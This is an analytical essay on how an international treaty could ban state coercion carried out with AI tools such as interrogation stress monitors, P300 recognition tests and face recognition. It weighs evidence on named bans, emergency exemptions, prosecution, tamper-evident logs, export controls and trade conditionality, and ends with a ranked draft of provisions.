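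Rejali found that monitoring drives torturers towards methods that leave no marks. Monitoring should also drive states towards forms of AI-enabled coercion that are harder to detect, and they may switch methods faster. Officers have to learn torture techniques from one another and practise them, whereas a ministry can install a new program in every police station in a week.

No comparable body of research exists on what protects people the state coerces outside custody, such as the families with blocked bank cards.

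AI most threatens Simmons's finding that treaties work mainly through people who organise inside the country. Her evidence comes from before police could automatically pick faces out of a crowd. If face recognition keeps people from protesting, as the Chinese evidence suggests, it weakens the pressure that was supposed to raise s. In the example, if the treaty had raised s only to 0.15, the expected penalty would have been 7.5 even with d still at 0.5, and the coercion would have continued.

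In one respect, AI could make a treaty easier to comply with. Neumayer noted that governments often fail to stop torture because ministers do not fully control junior officers. A ministry that runs a central platform has much more control, since it can see who uses the system and switch it off. A government that wanted to comply could end some kinds of AI-enabled coercion in a day, whereas it might need years to retrain police who beat suspects. Human Rights Watch has called on China to shut down the Xinjiang platform and delete the data it collected. Deleting the data would protect people from its further use but also destroy much of the best evidence of whom officials detained and why, unless someone first put a copy beyond the police's reach.

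## Which design features would make a prohibition bind?

People drafting a ban on AI-enabled coercion can make breaches easier to notice and give them more serious consequences, but they cannot control how much a government wants to break the ban. Almost every clause that does either may also discourage some governments from joining. Each clause should therefore be judged on the evidence that it works, how many governments it would keep out, and whether it suits software.

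### Named practices or broad principles

A ban on a specific practice would leave a ministry less room to argue than a general principle does. A ministry could argue for years that its stress monitor respects human dignity, one of the principles in the AI Framework Convention. If a treaty said that no official may use a system to estimate the stress, emotions or memories of a person in custody in order to question him, a judge would need to know only whether an official had done so.

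The evidence that precise wording makes a prohibition bind is encouraging but indirect. Tanker owners obeyed a rule about ballast tanks after years of ignoring limits on discharges, and Lupu found that the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights improved respect for the rights whose violation victims can most easily prove. Neither case is a comparison between precise and vague versions of the same treaty, and the tanker owners may have complied partly because ports could detain their ships.

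Few states would stay out of a treaty because it bans a named practice they do not use. But interrogators can work around such a ban, for instance by filming an ordinary interview and analysing the recording overnight. Drafters could limit this by defining systems by what they do rather than what their makers call them, and by covering analysis before, during and after questioning. They would also need a medical exception, so that a doctor could monitor a detainee's heart without showing the readings to the police. The text should keep a general clause against coercion with any other AI system, or lawyers will read the list of named practices as permission for everything it leaves out.

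### Security exemptions and emergencies

Under Article 2 of the Torture Convention, no exceptional circumstances, not even war, can justify torture. This clause did not stop the CIA from torturing detainees, but it meant that the Justice Department could not simply declare an emergency and suspend the rule. Its lawyers had to redefine torture instead, in a memo that the department later withdrew. The benefit is modest, and the evidence for it comes from one case.

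A new treaty that never let governments suspend its rules could deter many states from joining, perhaps including some of those most likely to obey it. Some treaties, including the Covenant, let governments suspend certain rights in an emergency if they do so openly. Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss found in 2011 that the governments that did this most often were stable democracies and others whose judges could check the executive. A dictator with obedient judges seldom needs to announce a suspension.

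A national security exemption would be especially damaging in a ban on AI-enabled coercion, because an intelligence service can run software for the police without moving a prisoner or any equipment. A narrow ban without exceptions seems the best compromise. It could cover stress monitors in interrogation and the blocking of medicine to force obedience, while leaving governments some freedom to use face recognition after a bombing.

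### Crimes, lawsuits and tainted evidence

In the 16 countries that Carver and Handley studied, prosecuting torturers had the second-strongest link with less torture. A duty to criminalise torture is only a first step towards prosecution. Edwards, then the UN's rapporteur on torture, counted at least 108 countries with a separate crime of torture in 2023, when the Torture Convention had 173 members.

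A ban on AI-enabled coercion should make it a crime to order or knowingly use a forbidden system, or to delete the system's records. Prosecutors could prove the deletion without showing how much a detainee had suffered or which of the people present had intended the suffering.

Victims also need a right to sue, because prosecutors often work closely with the police they would have to charge. The Torture Convention requires states to provide redress, but when the United States ratified it, it declared that it had to allow such lawsuits only over torture in territory under its jurisdiction. A new treaty could let victims sue over the conduct of a state's officials wherever they act. Powell and Staton expected strong courts to deter states from ratifying, which would mean fewer states join a treaty with this clause, but only one of their five measures supported that expectation.

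Barring coerced evidence from trials makes a forced confession useless there, which lowers B, the benefit of coercion in the decision rule. The Torture Convention bars statements that officials obtained through torture, but this ban does not mention ill-treatment or evidence found through such statements. In *Gäfgen v. Germany*, police threatened a kidnapper, who told them where he had left a boy's body. The German courts excluded his early confessions but admitted the body and the tyre tracks beside it. The European Court of Human Rights still found the trial fair, largely because he had confessed again in court.

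AI makes that gap more important. Police could show a suspect photographs during a P300 test, see that he recognised a flat, search it and find leaflets. They could then use the leaflets in court without mentioning the test. A useful rule would exclude the leaflets too, unless the police could show that they had found the flat some other way.

There is little evidence that rules excluding coerced confessions change how police behave. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out Andrew Wilson's confession in 1987, but suspects kept accusing Jon Burge's officers of torture for several years afterwards. Exclusion also doesn't protect people whom the police want to frighten rather than convict.

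### Visits and logs

More than 170 states have joined the Torture Convention, but only about half as many have joined its Optional Protocol, which allows inspectors into their cells. The gap suggests that compulsory visits could roughly halve a treaty's membership, though some of the remaining states may just be slow to join. Since early access to a lawyer seems to protect detainees better than visits do, a treaty on AI should also require police to admit a lawyer within the first hour and tell the lawyer what software they are using.

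No one has yet tested whether mandatory logs reduce coercion, but logs suit AI better than any other kind of oversight. The main danger is that the police will edit them. To deter this, each station could calculate a short code from the day's log every night and send it to an outside body. Changing even one line of the log would change the code, so an inspector could recalculate the code months later and see whether anyone had altered the file. The outside body would never hold any detainee's data.

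If a log was missing, judges could presume that the detainee's account was true. This would make it riskier for officers to switch off the recording on the official program, though it would not catch those who used a second, unrecorded program on a private laptop.

### Reservations, exit and voting

The landmine treaty and the Optional Protocol both forbid reservations, but the Protocol lets a new member postpone one of its two systems of visits for up to three years. Such a delay is probably a better concession than a reservation because it ends. The American reservation to the Convention against Torture in 1994 helped the Justice Department approve the CIA's methods eleven years later. However, the United States might well have stayed out of the convention if it had not been allowed to make a reservation.

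Rules that delay withdrawal have a weaker record. The landmine treaty's six-month notice period did not keep Finland or its neighbours in the treaty, and its rule against leaving during a war did not stop Ukraine from using mines. The more useful rule keeps states responsible for what they did before leaving. A government that withdrew would still have to preserve its logs and answer cases about earlier interrogations.

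To get clauses like these into a treaty, supporters may have to avoid a consensus rule like the one that weakened the text on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The conference that finished the landmine treaty, in Oslo in 1997, could decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for the mines in Korea, the other states refused, and the United States never joined. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within a week.

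Poirier and Hoffman found some sign that treaties have less effect the larger the forum that negotiates them. They suggest this is because states weaken the text to satisfy everyone. Treaties from economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies and human rights organisations did not. But economic bodies mostly write trade treaties, so the difference may have little to do with the forum.

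### The trade in torture equipment

All the clauses discussed so far are meant to change how a government treats people in its power. A trade rule instead restrains the companies that supply the government. A firm in Lyon that sells equipment used for torture in another country gains little from the torture beyond the price of the equipment, and a French court can fine the firm.

The EU has had such a rule since 2005. The current version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2019), sorts goods into two main tiers. Goods with no practical use except execution, torture or ill-treatment are banned outright. Companies may not export, import or transport them through the EU, arrange sales of them between other countries, train foreign buyers to use them, or show them at trade fairs. There are narrow exceptions for museums, and for displays at a fair that do not promote sales to buyers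 outside the EU. Equipment that has a proper police use but also carries a material risk of abuse needs an export licence, which the authorities must refuse if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the buyer might use it for torture. (A separate list covers drugs used in lethal injections.)

The regulation does not restrict sales within the EU, on the theory that its members have already outlawed torture at home.

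Between 2017 and 2021, exporters submitted 1,333 licence applications, and the authorities rejected about 3 per cent. That could mean that officials rarely say no, or that companies don't apply when they expect a refusal. Nobody seems to have measured whether the regulation reduced torture in the countries that used to buy the goods. Police there might have bought from other suppliers or gone back to beating people with their fists.

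There is still no worldwide equivalent. In her 2023 report, Edwards proposed a treaty with the same two tiers and listed twenty types of equipment she considered inherently cruel, inhuman or degrading. They include thumb-cuffs, spiked batons, cage beds, hoods, electric shock belts and a weapon that heats skin with a beam of radio waves. An item belongs on the list if its design inflicts unacceptable pain or humiliation, or if officers could achieve the same purpose by less harmful means. Ordinary handcuffs, tear gas, tasers and water cannon go in the controlled tier.

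Edwards's treaty would go further than the EU's regulation. Members would also have to stop making and using the twenty types of equipment and destroy their stocks. The rules would cover finance and insurance. They would also cover gifts, because governments sometimes donate equipment to foreign police without any export check. Edwards thinks such controls would be compatible with world trade law, which allows exceptions for security and public morals.

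She found more than 335 companies in 54 countries that made or promoted goods in the banned tier, nearly half of them in Asia. This trade would be hard to close down because if one government stops its own companies, buyers can turn to many others.

### Where the proposal stands

The UN General Assembly began studying common standards for torture-free trade in 2019. In 2022 an expert group set out two options, a binding treaty and non-binding standards, according to Amnesty International's *Essential Elements of a Torture-Free Trade Treaty* (2022). Most of the experts thought a ban on inherently abusive goods was feasible. When their chair presented the report, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Singapore raised concerns, according to Omega Research Foundation's *The path to an international torture free trade treaty*.

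The EU went ahead and replaced its own lists, last updated in 2016, through the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 21.5.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2025). The changes took effect on 20 August 2025, according to the British notice *NTE 2025/24* (2025). Omega Research Foundation's *European Union Significantly Strengthens Region-Wide Efforts to End the Torture Trade* (2025) lists hoods, gang chains, weighted batons and reinforced whips among the newly banned goods. Edwards would ban every weapon that gives an electric shock on contact, but the EU still does not.

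Bans also need someone to enforce them. At the Milipol security fair in Paris in 2025, Edwards reported abusive equipment on display. The organisers made companies remove it and closed the stall of one state-owned firm that refused, according to Global Issues' *The World’s Right-Handed and Left-Handed Torturers* (2025).

In March 2026 an alliance of more than 60 governments told the Human Rights Council that there were still no global rules (Global Alliance for Torture-free Trade's *HRC61* (2026)). Edwards published detailed recommendations for a treaty in May, and campaigners welcomed them (Omega Research Foundation's *Torture-Free Trade Network welcomes the UN Special Rapporteur on Torture’s vision* (2026)). Her term ended in July. The Council of Europe, whose guidance is not binding, is reviewing its lists of banned and controlled goods. A draft report there proposes a review every two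 years, and campaigners want contact shock weapons added to the banned list and police batons to the controlled list (Amnesty International's *CoE* (2026)).

Membership is the main problem. Edwards named China, the EU, Israel, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States as major producers, but of these only the EU and its members belong to the alliance. The American government also has a growing stake as a buyer. In August 2026 it announced a plan to spend $10–20 million on electric shock gloves for immigration agents (Human Rights Watch, *US ICE to Deploy Dangerous ‘Electric Shock Gloves’*, 2026). Gloves that shock on contact would almost certainly fall in Edwards's banned tier, so the United States would have to destroy them if it joined her treaty.

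### Whether software can go on the list

All twenty of Edwards's banned items are physical objects. A stress monitor is harder to list than a shock baton.

Most components of AI used for coercion also have innocent uses. A camera that reads a pulse can help a nurse, and similar software can warn a lorry driver that he is falling asleep. The EU bans only goods with no other practical use, so the same rule would not cover most AI components. Edwards's test, based on whether less harmful means are available, fits better because police can interview a suspect without reading his pulse.

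Software is also easy to copy. To equip 1,000 police stations with batons, a smuggler has to move 1,000 batons, and if customs stop 95 per cent of them, only 50 get through. A ministry that wants a program needs only one copy, which it can then install at every station. If it makes 20 independent attempts to get that copy, each with a 95 per cent chance of failing, it has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding (1 − 0.95²⁰).

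The EU regulation defines an export as goods leaving its customs territory, which fits downloads poorly. It also leaves goods that the EU controls as dual-use items to a separate law. That law covers electronic transfers, and it can require a licence even for an unlisted surveillance product if the authorities warn the exporter that the buyer may use it for internal repression. But it defines such products by their capacity for covert surveillance, so it may not cover a stress monitor that police use openly.

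Trade controls would work better if they covered what a buyer still needs after receiving the first copy of a system. Many systems depend on updates, remote servers, technical support and special cameras, all of which a supplier can cut off. A vendor could also use an update to add a new function after an export licence is granted, so the licence should cover later versions. The table shows one way to divide the products.

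| Product | Innocent uses | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Stress display built for interrogators | Hardly any | Ban sale, support and updates |
| Platform that blocks services to punish a religious group | None | Ban |
| P300 recognition equipment | Medicine, brain research | License, and refuse police interrogators |
| Face recognition | Unlocking phones, finding missing people | License according to the buyer and use |
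| General language model | Very many | Leave off the list and ban the coercive use |

Trade controls fail for the case in the last row because anyone can download a capable model without a customs check and instruct it to plan an interrogation.

Lists also go out of date. The EU took nine years to revise its own, and Edwards warns that a worldwide list would be even harder to update. She therefore wants a clause that suspends trade in unlisted items when they are about to be used for torture. Members could also let a majority amend the list. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the EU recently added dual-use items that international export-control groups had failed to agree on unanimously.

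The standard of proof for refusing a licence could matter as much as the list of controlled goods. The EU asks whether the goods *might* be used for torture, while the UN's expert group proposed asking whether they *will* be. Officials can rarely show what a foreign police force will do with a general-purpose camera, so most AI products would get a licence under the UN group's wording.

### Tying market access to rights

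Governments can also use trade as a reward by opening their markets only to countries that respect human rights. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that Poirier and Hoffman linked to better results. Losing access to a large market is about the strongest penalty a human rights clause can carry.

In a 2005 study of trade agreements between 1976 and 2002, Hafner-Burton reported that agreements with "hard" human rights standards, which let a partner withdraw trade benefits after violations, were associated with less repression. She distinguished these from agreements with "soft" standards, which mention rights but carry no penalty.

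Spilker and Böhmelt (2012), in *The Impact of Preferential Trade Agreements on Governmental Repression Revisited*, replied that selection explains the result. A government that expects to torture has no reason to accept a clause that puts its exports at risk if it can get the same tariff cuts without one. Hard clauses would then appear mostly where they aren't needed. The effect disappeared when they extended the data to 2009 and used a matching method in which a computer searches for the weighting that makes countries with and without hard clauses most alike.

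Their main example is unconvincing. They contrast the EU's agreement with Chile, which had a hard human rights clause, with its agreement with Egypt, which they say did not mention human rights. But Article 2 of the Egyptian agreement makes respect for human rights an "essential element". The EU puts such clauses in nearly all its trade agreements, so its partners must often accept one to get a deal. Selection may still determine which states sign, but not quite in the way they describe.

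*Illiberal Human Rights Norms in Trade and the Effectiveness of Western Conditionalities* examines how the EU's trading partners behaved before and after signing agreements with it, from 1991 to 2019. One method compares each partner with a weighted mix of other countries with a similar earlier record. Jung found that countries were more likely to comply during negotiations than after ratification. The agreements still improved human rights in some countries after ratification, but less in those with many trade ties to other abusive governments. Jung describes the EU's influence as real but marginal and short-lived.

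A government has more reason to stop coercion before it signs a trade deal with the EU than afterwards. Suppose access to the EU market is worth 30 to the government and coercion is worth 10. Before the deal, it loses the whole 30 if it keeps coercing people and the EU walks away. After signing, it loses the 30 only if the EU suspends the deal. Jung knows of very few cases in which the EU has enforced a human rights clause, mainly against African countries decades ago. If the government puts the chance of suspension at 2 per cent, its expected loss is 0.6, far less than the 10 it gets from coercion, so it can go back to coercing people.

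An AI clause should therefore require as much as possible in advance. Before tariffs fall, the partner could publish an inventory of its police software, remove the banned systems and let inspectors verify the removal. The EU could then release the benefits in stages, each after a new inspection, so that the partner always had something left to lose. The later stages matter because a ministry that switches off a central platform to get the deal can switch it back on just as quickly.

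Fewer governments may accept human rights conditions in trade agreements in future. Jung reports that agreements among autocracies already make up about 28 per cent of all preferential trade agreements, and these usually have no such conditions. Even Canada and Australia have resisted the EU's human rights clauses as irrelevant or insulting.

### A strict treaty or a popular one

A strict treaty would ban specific practices without exception and provide for inspection visits, logs and a right to sue. A weak one would state principles, include a security exemption and rely on governments to report on themselves. The better choice depends on which states would join each treaty and how they would then behave. The numbers below are invented and assume a world of 100 states.

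| | Democracies with strong courts | States in transition | Secure autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| People coerced in each, per year | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Strict treaty: members, and cut in coercion | 20 join, 50% | 10 join, 20% | 2 join, 0% |
| People spared by the strict treaty | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Weak treaty: members, and cut in coercion | 38 join, 5% | 27 join, 5% | 25 join, 0% |
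| People spared by the weak treaty | 190 | 1,350 | 0 |

The strict treaty has 32 members and spares 3,000 people. The weak one has 90 members and spares 1,540.

A democracy with strong courts is the state most likely to hesitate before joining a strict treaty, because its own judges would enforce it, and for the same reason the treaty would bind it if it joined. A weak treaty would add little in such a state, since the constitution probably protects people better already.

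Which treaty spares more people depends on the states in transition. If only two of them joined the strict treaty instead of ten, it would spare 1,400 people, slightly fewer than the weak one. If the weak treaty cut coercion in these states by 12 per cent instead of 5, because campaigners and lawyers made good use of even vague promises, it would spare 3,430 people, more than the strict one. Simmons's findings give some support to this second possibility. But a new government that fears its predecessors' return may prefer strict rules, which its predecessors would find harder to undo. It may also need money and training to comply, and offering these would probably bring in more such states than weakening the text.

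A secure autocracy can join a weak treaty without giving anything up, then cite its membership in its own defense. Conrad and Ritter found that the Torture Convention reduced torture under secure leaders, but they attribute this to lawsuits, which a ruler who controls the judges has little reason to fear. Trade controls are more likely to affect such a ruler, if his suppliers' governments adopt them.

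A small membership also weakens a prohibition most when it covers trade. If twenty states stop using stress monitors on detainees, those detainees are better off whatever other states do. But when the same states stop selling the monitors, buyers can turn to companies elsewhere. A ban on use can therefore start with a few states and strict terms, while a ban on sales needs the main producing states to join.

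The two could be separate treaties, or a main treaty and a protocol, as with the Torture Convention and the optional protocol that provides for inspection visits. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in later work that a group that starts with its keenest members and admits others gradually tends to end up with deeper commitments than one that admits everybody at once. This supports starting with the strict version.

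### A draft

The provisions below run from the best supported to the least.

| | Draft provision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Police admit a lawyer and an independent doctor from the first hour of detention and tell the lawyer what software they use | Strongest link with lower torture across 16 countries; the part about software is untested |
| 2 | Members prosecute officials who order or use banned systems or delete their logs, and victims can sue | Second-strongest link in the same study; effective courts go with less torture |
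| 3 | Members ban named practices, defined by what a system does | Indirect, from oil tankers and from rights that victims can prove |
| 4 | Inspectors visit without warning and can check tamper-evident logs | Small effect for visits, none yet measured for logs |
| 5 | Members grant trade benefits in stages, after inspection | Disputed, but partners behave better while negotiating |
| 6 | Courts exclude evidence from banned systems, including leads | Sound reasoning, few cases |
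| 7 | Members ban or license exports, support and updates | No measured effect on torture |
| 8 | No reservations; a year's notice to leave; duties for past acts continue | A few cases, with mixed results |
| 9 | No security exemption and no suspension of the named bans in emergencies | Mostly legal argument |

This order reflects the evidence for each clause, not its importance. A negotiator who dropped the ninth clause to win over a few interior ministers could lose much of what the other clauses achieve, because the police could then hand their stress monitor to the intelligence service, where the lawyer, the inspectors and the judge could not reach it. Dropping the year's notice would do much less harm, since a government that wants to keep its software will more often hide it than withdraw.
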